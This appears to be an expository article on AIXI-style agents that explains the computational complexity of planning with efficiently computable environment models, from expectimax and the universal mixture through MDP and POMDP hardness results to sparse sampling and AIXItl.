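# AIXI-style agents and efficiently computable environment models: what prediction, planning and utility cost

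## The agent, its predictor and the question of cost

AIXI is a mathematical model of an artificial agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with decision theory. The agent predicts by weighing every computable explanation of the data, favouring the simple ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. An AIXI-style agent keeps this design but may use any predictor of its environment, including one far less general than Solomonoff's. AIXI itself is incomputable, so much of the later work examines how much computation the design needs when a computer can run the predictor quickly.

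### Actions, percepts and environments

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ lists the actions and percepts before step $t$. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor or a separate module supplies the reward.

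A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps each history to the next action. An environment model, or predictor, is a rule $\nu$ that gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of the next percept from the history and the chosen action. This probability can depend on the whole history, whereas in a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next percept depends only on the last observation and the last action. A percept at step 1,000 may therefore depend on an action at step 3. Situations may never recur, and a bad action may lead into a trap that the agent cannot escape. The only restriction is that percepts cannot depend on future actions.

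Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a history gives the probability of a whole sequence of percepts, for a given sequence of actions:

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which $\nu$ assigns no probability. The conditional probability of the last percept is the probability of the whole sequence divided by the probability of the sequence without that percept.

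### Value and effective horizon

The value of a policy is the reward it can expect, with later rewards weighted by a discount $\gamma_k$:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi[\,r_k \mid h_{<t}\,], \qquad \text{where } \Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi$ is taken over the futures that arise when $\pi$ picks the actions and $\nu$ supplies the percepts. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the total remaining weight, keeps the value between 0 and 1. After every history, an optimal policy attains the highest possible value, and an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of it.

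Since no reward exceeds 1, rewards after the next $H$ steps can change the value by at most $\Gamma_{t+H}/\Gamma_t$. The effective horizon for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the smallest $H$ for which this ratio is at most $\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ with constant $\gamma < 1$, the ratio equals $\gamma^H$ at every step, so the horizon never changes. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the horizon is 59 steps for a tolerance of 0.05 and 90 steps for a tolerance of 0.01. Recent work such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses this definition. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the rougher figure $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 steps for the same discount, although about 36% of the weight lies beyond step 20.

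Legg and Hutter also object to giving a universal agent any constant horizon, because for every horizon some task needs a longer one. They consider the weights $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$ instead, which make the effective horizon grow with the agent's age. At step 100, with a tolerance of 0.05, it is roughly 1,900 steps. The choice of weights directly affects how much computation the agent needs, because the horizon is how far ahead it has to plan.

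### Expectimax, and an example by hand

Suppose the agent lives for $m$ steps and does not discount. It then chooses its action by the expectimax formula:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\nu(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m}).$$

The bracket holds the total reward along one possible future. The factor $\nu(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m})$ is the probability of that future's percepts, given the history so far and the actions from $t$ to $m$. Each sum averages over a percept, which the agent does not control, and each maximum picks the best action, which it does. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the action itself instead of its value. The order has to be chronological, because the choice at step $t+1$ may depend on the percept at step $t$. A recursion expresses the same calculation more compactly:

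$$V(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[r + V(hae)\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the reward in $e$, and $V$ is zero once the last step is over.

Take an agent with two steps to live. Its actions are left and right, and its percepts are a win, with reward 1, and a loss, with reward 0. The predictor, with invented numbers, gives a win probability of 0.6 for left at the first step and 0.5 for right. Its probabilities for the second step depend on what happened at the first:

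| First action | First percept | Probability of that percept | Win probability if left comes next | Win probability if right comes next | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | win | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| left | loss | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| right | win | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| right | loss | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The calculation starts at the end. The last column holds the value of the second step after each first-step outcome, on the assumption that the agent then acts as well as it can. Averaging over the first percept gives

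- left: $0.6 \times (1 + 0.4) + 0.4 \times (0 + 0.2) = 0.92$
- right: $0.5 \times (1 + 0.9) + 0.5 \times (0 + 0.7) = 1.30$

So the agent goes right, although left has the higher expected reward for the first step alone. It then goes left after a win and right after a loss. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would do worse. If it started with right, its expected reward would be 1.10 whether it went left or right next. Choosing the second action after seeing the first percept adds 0.20.

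The example needs ten win probabilities from the predictor, two for the first step and eight for the second. Over $n$ steps the same procedure needs $2(4^n-1)/3$ probabilities, which is about 730 billion for $n = 20$. Hutter's 2000 paper describes much larger worlds, with action and percept words of about $2^{16}$ bits, as from a video camera, and a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ steps. A single layer of the calculation then has about $2^{65{,}536}$ branches.

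### The universal mixture

The example took the predictor for granted. If the designer knows the true environment, usually written $\mu$, then $\mu$ goes into the formula and only calculation remains. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this part unremarkable, "the essence of sequential decision theory". AIXI is for the case in which nobody knows $\mu$. It plans against the universal mixture,

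$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a very large class that includes every computable environment, and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long starts with about one in a million. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability it assigned to that percept. If two environments start with equal weights and one assigns each percept a probability of 0.9 while the other assigns 0.1, the odds are 81 to 1 in favor of the first after two percepts.

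An equivalent construction runs a universal computer on a program of random bits and assigns each sequence of percepts the probability that the computer prints it. Some programs print a few percepts and then never print another, so the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than one. A probability assignment with this defect is a semimeasure.

Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, for prediction without actions. According to Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, that first presentation was not fully rigorous, and Leonid Levin made the theory mathematically rigorous in 1970 and 1971. Solomonoff later proved that the mixture learns any computable source of data. The expected squared errors of its probabilities, summed over all time, stay below about $0.35\,K(\mu)$, apart from a fixed constant. Sterkenburg also discusses a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary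 Putnam, which implies that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. A predictor that covers a whole class of environments may therefore have to lie outside that class.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent acts. Leike shows that a Bayesian agent learns to correctly estimate the value of the policy it follows if its class of environments contains the true one. It may not learn the value of actions it never tries, because it gets no evidence about them.

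AIXI is optimal only in a limited sense. By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward according to its mixture of environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* adds that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in one. But Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. Hutter's example of heaven and hell shows two environments in which no single policy does well. In one, taking action 1 first brings reward 1 forever and taking action 0 first brings nothing forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Leike concludes that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", meaning relative to the choice of prior weights. In what follows, "optimal"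 means optimal according to the agent's own predictor, and an agent that is optimal in this sense can still do badly in the world.

### Two jobs inside one agent

The expectimax formula combines prediction and planning. Prediction gives the probability of a percept after a given history and action. Planning uses many of these probabilities to choose an action. In the two-step example, each prediction was one table look-up, and planning took ten look-ups and a little arithmetic. Utility takes almost no computation there, because the percepts include the rewards and the agent only has to add them up. An agent that scores whole histories by some other rule must compute that rule as well.

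An agent may or may not lie in the same complexity class as its predictor. If it does, an advance in prediction would bring a comparable advance in action, with planning adding only a modest amount of computation. The count of 730 billion makes this look doubtful, and planning can be hard even when the model is easy to compute. But the count applies only to an exhaustive search of the tree of futures, and a more efficient method may exist for some or all environments.

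To ask the question precisely, we restate the agent's task as a yes/no problem, such as whether some policy reaches a value above a given threshold within a given horizon. P is the class of yes/no problems that a program can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input, such as whether a road network connects two given towns. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. An example is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. The assignment itself is the proof, and a program can check it quickly even though finding it may take very long.

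PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. In the game of Hex, two players take turns filling the cells of an $n \times n$ board, so at most $n^2$ moves can follow any position. A program can determine whether the player to move can force a win by trying every line of play one at a time, keeping only the current line in memory, so this problem is in PSPACE. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. A problem is hard for PSPACE if every problem in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time, and complete for PSPACE if it also belongs to the class.

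AIXI needs a coarser scale, which ignores time and memory and considers only what a program can compute at all. A quantity is computable if a program can produce it to any requested accuracy and then stop, as with the square root of 2. It is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below, even if the program can't determine how close it is. The probability that a random program eventually halts is an example. One can approach it by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each as it halts. The sum only rises, but one can't tell from it how much is still missing. The universal mixture is lower semicomputable for the same reason, and every environment in $\mathcal{M}$ is lower semicomputable by definition.

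A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce successive guesses that converge to it, even if there is no way to tell when they have settled. For example, a program can guess whether program A halts and program B runs forever by running both. It starts with no, changes to yes if A halts while B is still running, and changes back to no if B later halts. The guess changes at most twice, but while it is yes, there is no general way to tell whether it will change again. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted for a preliminary answer. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable, because otherwise ordinary computers could not approximate it and it could not guide practical research.

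### What an "efficient" environment is

Papers that consider only efficient environments define "efficient" in more than one way. The strictest common definition is that the environment is efficiently evaluable, meaning that a program computes its probabilities in time polynomial in the length of the history. The table in the example satisfies this trivially.

A weaker requirement is that a polynomial-time program computes the probability of every sequence correctly up to a constant factor. This is enough for some theorems about learning, but it can be too weak for planning. The probability of the next percept is a ratio of two sequence probabilities. If each can be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, the ratio can be off by a factor of 4, so a true probability of 0.1 can come out anywhere between 0.025 and 0.4. An error of that size can easily reverse the ranking of two actions.

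An environment is efficiently samplable if a program can draw percepts from it in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can compute their probabilities. Suppose the history contains a logical formula, and the environment sets each variable by a coin toss and pays a reward of 1 if the formula comes out true. This step is easy to simulate, but computing the exact probability of the reward requires counting all the assignments that make the formula true. Even deciding whether the probability is above zero is the NP problem from before. About 18,000 draws are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, but no number of draws that fits in a reasonable time can distinguish a probability of zero from one of $2^{-100}$.

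With a small set of percepts, an efficiently evaluable environment is also efficiently samplable, since a program can compute the probability of each percept and draw accordingly. The formula example suggests that the converse fails. Sampling a whole run from the start can also be easier than continuing from a given history. For example, an environment might choose two large primes at random, show their product, and later reveal the smaller prime. Simulating the whole run is easy, because the simulator picks the primes itself. Continuing from a history that already contains the product requires factoring it, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that on an ordinary computer. A planner that works by simulation faces the harder problem, because it always starts from the history it has seen.

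## 1985 to 2002: planning with a known, efficient model

If an agent has an exact model of its environment and can evaluate it efficiently, it has nothing left to learn and each prediction takes little computation. Almost all the remaining computation is planning. The planner receives a program for the environment, the history so far and the number of steps left, and must return the next action. A horizon of 100 steps counts as an input of length 100, even though the numeral has only three digits, so the planner is allowed more time when the horizon is longer.

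### The cost of expectimax

With two actions and two percepts, there are about a million possible futures at horizon 10 ($4^{10}$) and about $10^{12}$ at horizon 20 ($4^{20}$). A computer that evaluates a million futures per second takes about one second for horizon 10, 13 days for horizon 20 and 37,000 years for horizon 30.

Expectimax still takes far less computation than comparing policies one by one. A ten-step policy specifies an action for each of the 1,023 percept sequences after which the agent may have to act, so there are $2^{1023}$ policies. The recursion avoids enumerating them by settling each later choice separately before comparing the earlier ones.

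The search also needs little memory, because a program can try the futures one at a time, as in Hex. At each level of this depth-first search, it keeps only the action and percept under trial, a running sum for that action and the best value so far. At horizon 20, it keeps 20 such records. The numbers in them stay short, because a product of $m$ probabilities with $b$ binary digits each has at most $bm$ digits. The predictor needs some working memory too, but the program can reuse it for each prediction.

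A predictor that runs in polynomial memory gives an agent that runs in polynomial memory, so in this sense PSPACE is closed under planning. Exponential time is closed too, since exponentially many predictions that each take exponential time still take exponential time in total. The argument fails for polynomial time because the planner makes exponentially many predictions, however fast each one is. A cleverer planner might need fewer predictions, but this is very unlikely for some environments.

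### A formula as an environment

Planning is already hard in an environment without any randomness. Take a logical formula with $n$ variables, and let the agent's action at step $i$ set variable $i$ to true or false. The percepts are blank until the last step, when the environment evaluates the formula and pays a reward of 1 if it is true. With the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3),$$

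the agent earns the reward by playing true, false, true.

This environment takes very little computation to run, but planning in it is hard. An optimal agent collects the reward whenever some assignment satisfies the formula, so running the agent and checking the final reward would show whether the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time planner would therefore make P equal to NP. The same is true of a planner that is only approximately optimal, because the best possible value is either 1 or 0, and when it is 1, a deterministic policy with a value within 0.9 of it must also earn the reward.

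A single environment is enough for all formulas. It draws a formula at random, encodes it in the first percepts and then lets the agent play. An optimal policy acts as well as possible after every history, so it has to solve every formula that the environment could have shown.

Deterministic planning is no harder than NP. If some sequence of actions reaches a given total reward, the sequence is a short proof, which a program can check by simulating the environment.

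### Games against nature

*Games against nature* (Papadimitriou, 1985) studies games in which chance makes some of the moves. In one version, an agent and a fair coin take turns setting the variables of a Boolean formula, and each percept reports the latest toss. The problem is to decide whether some policy makes the formula true with probability above one half.

The order of the moves now matters. The formula $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$ is true exactly when the two variables differ. If the coin sets $x_1$ and the agent then sets $x_2$, the agent picks the opposite value and always wins. If the agent moves first, it wins half the time whatever it does. A list of actions therefore no longer proves that the agent can win. A plan has to include a response to every sequence of tosses, and with 50 tosses there are $2^{50}$ sequences.

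A proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard can start from the same game with an opponent in place of the coin. The opponent tries to make the formula false. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Now put the coin back:

- If the agent could force a win against the opponent, the same strategy wins against every sequence of tosses, so the value of the game is 1.
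- If it could not, then for every policy there is at least one sequence of tosses that defeats it. With $k$ tosses, that sequence has probability $2^{-k}$, so the value is at most $1 - 2^{-k}$.

An algorithm that can tell a value of 1 from a slightly lower one can therefore solve the game with the opponent. Adding a few coin tosses shifts the threshold from 1 to one half, as in Papadimitriou's question. The depth-first search solves the problem in polynomial memory, so the problem is PSPACE-complete, and planning in a random environment can be as hard as planning against a hostile opponent.

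This proof alone does not settle whether approximate planning is easier. With 100 tosses, the two cases may differ by only $2^{-100}$, so an agent that only has to come within 0.01 of the best value does not need to tell them apart.

### The environment as a verifier

A result about interactive proofs closes this gap. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that the answer to some problem is yes. The verifier runs in polynomial time, can toss coins, and exchanges messages with the prover before accepting or rejecting. Some prover must convince it with high probability when the answer is yes, and every prover must fail with high probability when the answer is no. In 1990, Adi Shamir built on a protocol by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan to prove that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result usually written IP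 = PSPACE.

The earlier protocol, which proves how many assignments satisfy a formula, shows why checking can take so much less computation than proving. The formula becomes a polynomial $p(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$ when 1 stands for true, 0 stands for false, multiplication replaces "and", and $1-x$ replaces "not $x$". This polynomial equals 1 on assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 on the others. The prover claims that the sum of $p$ over all assignments is some number $S$. The prover and verifier then proceed as follows, doing all arithmetic modulo a large prime $q$.

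1. The prover sends a polynomial $g$ in the single variable $x_1$, supposedly the sum of $p$ over all values of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = S$ and rejects if this fails.
3. The verifier draws a random number $r_1$ between 0 and $q-1$. The prover now has to defend the claim that the remaining sum, with $x_1$ fixed at $r_1$, equals $g(r_1)$.
4. They repeat this for the other variables. At the end no sum remains, and the verifier evaluates $p(r_1,\ldots,r_n)$ itself.

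If the first claim is false, the prover can pass the check only by sending a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most $d/q$ per round. With 50 variables, degree 10 and a prime $q$ near a billion, a dishonest prover succeeds less than once in a million attempts. An honest prover has to add up $2^{49}$ terms for each value of the first polynomial. Shamir extended the method to formulas with an opponent. The verifier then also has to handle products over the opponent's choices, so Shamir added rounds that keep the degrees low.

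The verifier can be treated as the environment and the prover as the agent. The agent's actions encode the prover's messages one bit at a time, the percepts encode the verifier's random numbers, and the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts. The probability of each percept is trivial to compute because the verifier reveals all its coin tosses in this protocol, and the final check takes polynomial time. The environment is therefore efficiently evaluable in the strictest sense.

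Even a very rough approximation to optimal play is PSPACE-hard. The best value is 1 if the answer is yes and close to 0 if it is no, so estimating the value to within 0.4 is enough to solve any problem in PSPACE. A policy within 0.9 of the best would also be enough, because its chance of reward is at least 0.1 if the answer is yes, and a hundred simulated runs would then almost certainly contain a success.

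These reductions need a horizon that grows with the problem. Under geometric discounting with a fixed $\gamma$ and a fixed tolerance, the effective horizon is constant, and so is the number of futures, although with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a tolerance of 0.05 that number is $4^{59}$, or about $3 \times 10^{35}$. The weights $1/k^2$ produce a growing horizon, which makes the problem hard again. If a game starts at step $t$ and lasts $t$ steps, about half the remaining weight lies after its end. An environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step after a win, and 0 otherwise, can make that half depend on the outcome of a single hard game.

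### Tables and programs

Planning in a known Markov decision process is nevertheless a routine calculation in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the textbook algorithms assume a much longer description of the model. In such a process, the agent sees the current state and needs no earlier history to predict the next one. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, assume for some of their results that the input lists every transition probability, which takes $N \times N \times M$ entries for $N$ states and $M$ actions.

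Given the table, a program can work backward from the last step. It computes the value of each state with one step to go, then with two steps to go, and so on. Histories that reach the same state at the same step have the same value from there on, so the program doesn't have to search the full tree of futures. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a horizon of 100, working backward takes about a billion multiplications, while the full tree could have $10^{400}$ branches.

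In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite-horizon, infinite-horizon discounted and infinite-horizon average-cost versions of the problem are all complete for P, which means that they are among the hardest problems in P. Dynamic programming, linear programming and successive approximation were already known to solve them in polynomial time. Because the problems are P-complete, using many processors at once probably can't speed up the solution dramatically. For deterministic processes, however, very fast parallel algorithms exist.

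A robot with 40 on/off variables has about $10^{12}$ states, so the table has about $10^{24}$ entries for each action, although a short program might describe the same robot. Liberatore (2004) points out that the size of an explicit description is always exponential in the number of state variables, and uses logical circuits instead. The formula games are Markov decision processes in this compact form, where the state is the assignment so far and the agent sees all of it. Backward induction takes time polynomial in the size of the table but exponential in the length of the program. An AIXI-style agent's predictor is a program, so planning time should be measured against the program's length.

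In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) analyzed the possible combinations of how compact the model is, how much of the state the agent sees, what kind of policy it may use and how many actions it has relative to the number of states. They found that almost every combination is complete for a known complexity class. According to their earlier technical report, *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), these classes range from problems that need only logarithmic memory, and that many processors can solve quickly, to problems that need exponential memory. The problems at the top of that range are proven to be intractable, without assuming that P differs from PSPACE.

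Even the way the horizon is written can change the problem's complexity class. In binary, 30 digits are enough for a billion steps, so working backward through every step takes exponential time in the length of the input. Kiefer, Novotný and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, proved that finding an exactly optimal policy with a binary horizon is complete for exponential time, even with an explicit table. This settled a question open since 1987. But for discounted problems, an approximate solution can be found much faster. Tseng's *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* (1990) gives an algorithm that finds an $\varepsilon$-approximation in time proportional to $\log H$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $H$ is the horizon and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so going from a thousand steps to a million only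 doubles the factor $\log H$.

### Hidden states

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an agent that sees only part of the world, such as one with a camera. It still has states and transition probabilities, but the agent receives only a signal that depends on the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, even when the model is given as an explicit table.

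A reduction from the formula game shows how a small table can define such a hard problem. Suppose the formula has $m$ clauses, all of which must be true. Before the first move, one clause is picked at random and hidden from the agent. The $n$ variables are then set in turn, some by the agent and some by coin flips, and at the end the agent gets a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is true. The state only has to record which clause was picked, which variable is next or has just received a value, and whether the clause is already true. This takes six states per clause-variable pair, plus a few for the start and end. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, that is about 240,000 states. Recording the whole assignment would take more than $2^{100}$.

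The agent doesn't know which clause counts, so it can be certain of the reward only if it makes every clause true, however the coin lands. Its value is therefore 1 exactly when it could still force a win if an opponent replaced the coin. The game takes $2n+2$ steps: two for each variable, one for the secret draw and one for the payoff. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis give the same figure in *Erratum*, correcting a misprint in the original paper.

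Backward induction fails because two histories that end with the same signal can require different actions, so the agent has to remember what happened earlier, as it does in the environments that AIXI faces. Leike and Hutter note that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when actions only gather information and never change the hidden state, and that planning in POMDPs without a limit on the horizon is undecidable. Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026) also start from the finite-horizon result in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, where they study agents that do not know their initial state and must allow for the possibility that an adversary chose it.

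| Form of the model | What the agent sees | Horizon | Complexity of exact planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | the state | written out at full length | P-complete |
| table | the state | written in binary | complete for exponential time |
| table | a signal | written out at full length | PSPACE-complete |
| circuit or program | the state | written out at full length | PSPACE-complete |

*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that considering only policies with short descriptions makes planning in POMDPs easier, but not solvable in polynomial time. The problem drops from PSPACE-complete to complete for the class NP$^{\text{PP}}$. A short policy can serve as a proof, as in NP, but checking it requires computing its expected reward, which amounts to counting the random outcomes that lead to each result.

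A short policy may also be much worse than the best one. Liberatore showed that for some compactly described processes, the size of every optimal policy grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the description, unless complexity classes that most researchers believe to be distinct are equal. In such an environment, even years of advance computation could not produce a compact optimal policy for the agent to use.

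### Planning by sampling

The results so far assume that the planner can compute probabilities. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, asked how well a planner can do with only a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. Their planning method also applies to AIXI-style environments if each history is treated as a state and the simulator can continue from any history.

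The algorithm builds a small random part of the tree of futures. From the current state, it tries each of the $k$ actions $C$ times and repeats this from every state it reaches, down to depth $H$. At the bottom it sets all values to zero. It then works back up and estimates the value of a state $s$ with $h$ steps to go as

$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat V_{h-1}(s_i) \Bigr],$$

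where $R(s,a)$ is the reward and $s_1,\ldots,s_C$ are the sampled next states. This is expectimax with a sample average in place of the exact one. After the agent has acted, the algorithm starts again from the new state.

The width $C$ does not depend on the number of states. A few thousand samples say very little about a distribution over $10^{12}$ states, but the algorithm only needs the average value of the next state, and a sample average of bounded numbers is accurate whatever the number of states. The errors also shrink on the way up the tree, because discounting reduces them at every level. If sampling adds an error of at most $\lambda$ per level, the total error $\alpha_h$ at height $h$ obeys

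$$\alpha_{h+1} = \gamma(\lambda + \alpha_h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha_H \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^H V_{\max}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, without the normalization used earlier. The first term falls as the tree gets wider, and the second falls as it gets deeper.

The running time is of order $(kC)^H$. For an environment with percepts from a video camera, this reduces Hutter's $2^{65{,}536}$ branches in a single layer to $kC$. With only two percepts, sampling does not reduce the branching. The guarantee requires a lot of computation in every environment. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted loss of 1 where the highest value is 10, the constants in the theorem give a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action at every node, so the bound on the running time is roughly $10^{872}$.

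Kearns and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the work. Because discounting makes deep estimates less important, the algorithm can take fewer samples at greater depths, and one scheme for doing this reduces the running time to about the square root of the original. The algorithm can merge nodes at the same depth that represent the same state, so the tree stays small when the agent can reach only a few states. It can also use an estimate of future value at the leaves instead of zero. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind MC-AIXI, concentrates its samples on promising branches.

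None of these measures removes the exponential dependence on the horizon, and Kearns and colleagues prove that no planner restricted to such a simulator can remove it in general. In a binary tree of depth $H$, for example, the agent goes left or right at each step and only one randomly chosen leaf gives a reward. The simulator provides no information about where to look for that leaf, so a planner has to try on the order of $2^H$ paths, or about a trillion at depth 40. Unlike the PSPACE results, this lower bound doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. But it applies only to planners that treat the environment as a black box, and a planner that can read the environment's program may find the location of the rewarding leaf written there.

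For a fixed discount, the algorithm's running time grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, while the lower bound grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$. Kearns and colleagues left open which of the two could be improved.

### Easy environments and typical ones

Planning is easy when actions have no lasting effects. If an agent bets on the weather, its bets change its rewards but not tomorrow's weather. However long the horizon, it can choose the best bet at each step separately, with one prediction for each combination of action and percept. The agent then needs only slightly more time than its predictor.

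A short horizon also reduces the computation needed. If the agent looks ahead no more than $\log_2 t$ steps after a history of length $t$, there are at most $t^2$ futures in the two-action, two-percept case. But after a million steps, the agent can look ahead only about 20. For longer horizons, the environment must have some structure that the planner can use. In the simplest case, the environment has a modest number of states that the agent can see, and backward induction works.

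If the environment has no such structure, the designer can restrict the policies instead. With 1,000 candidate policies and a total reward between 0 and 1, about 2,100 simulated runs of each policy are enough to find, with 95% confidence, one within 0.1 of the best candidate. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, extends this idea to infinite sets of policies. It shows that a finite amount of data, which depends on how complex the set is, can be enough even for infinitely large POMDPs. Even with enough data, searching a large set for its best policy can still take a very long time, and that policy may be bad if the set contains no good ones.

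PSPACE-hardness is a worst-case result. It implies that no polynomial-time planner handles every efficient environment, unless P equals PSPACE. Algorithms faster than exhaustive search may still exist for the hard environments. *An Improved Exponential-Time Approximation Algorithm for Fully-Alternating Games Against Nature* (2020) presents a faster algorithm for approximating the value of games in which the agent and chance strictly alternate, although its running time is still exponential.

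Typical formulas are not always hard either. Among random formulas with three variables per clause, those with few clauses are almost always satisfiable, and programs solve them quickly. The hardest have about 4.2 clauses per variable, where roughly half are satisfiable. An environment that nearly always gives the agent easy formulas is still hard to plan in by the worst-case standard. But if the hard formulas appear in one run out of a million, an agent that fails on all of them loses at most a millionth of the total value, measured from the start. Showing that fast agents do badly on ordinary runs of an efficient environment requires problems that are hard on average, and the best candidates come from cryptography.

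## 2000 to 2011: two computable agents, AIXItl and MC-AIXI

AIXI must learn a model of its environment as well as search for good actions, and it predicts with a universal mixture that no program can compute exactly. Hutter's AIXItl (2000) keeps the universal mixture as its standard of value but considers only short, fast policies. It comes with a very general theorem, but it would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose one action. MC-AIXI (2011) replaces the mixture with a much smaller one that a computer can evaluate quickly. It chooses an action within seconds on a workstation but can learn only fairly simple environments.

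### From bounded environments to bounded policies

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to shrink its class of environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* first considers a mixture over environment programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps. (For AIXItl, $t$ is a time limit, and $k$ numbers the cycles of action and percept.) There are about $2^l$ such programs, so evaluating the mixture once takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps. Expectimax needs an evaluation for every possible future, which brings the total to the order of

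$$(|\mathcal{A}|\,|\mathcal{E}|)^H \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

for $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $|\mathcal{E}|$ percepts and a horizon of $H$ steps. The factor $2^l$ comes from not knowing the environment, and the factor with the exponent $H$ comes from planning. If the agent only has to predict the next bit of a sequence, $H$ is 1, and Hutter notes that acting and predicting then take the same time to within a factor of 2.

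Hutter expects this agent to outperform any agent that runs a brute-force expectimax search on a single environment from the class. He considers that a weak result, because a brute-force chess program with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly. Good chess programs use shortcuts that a bound on environments does not capture.

AIXItl therefore searches through policies. Each candidate is a program $p$ that reads the history and outputs two things in every cycle $k$: an action, and an estimate $w_k$ of the reward that $p$ will collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action that comes with the highest estimate. Since any program could print a huge number, Hutter admits only programs for which there is a formal proof that

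$$w_k \le V_\xi^{p}(h_{<k}) \quad \text{in every cycle and after every history.}$$

The right-hand side is the expected future reward of $p$ under the universal mixture $\xi$. Underestimates are allowed.

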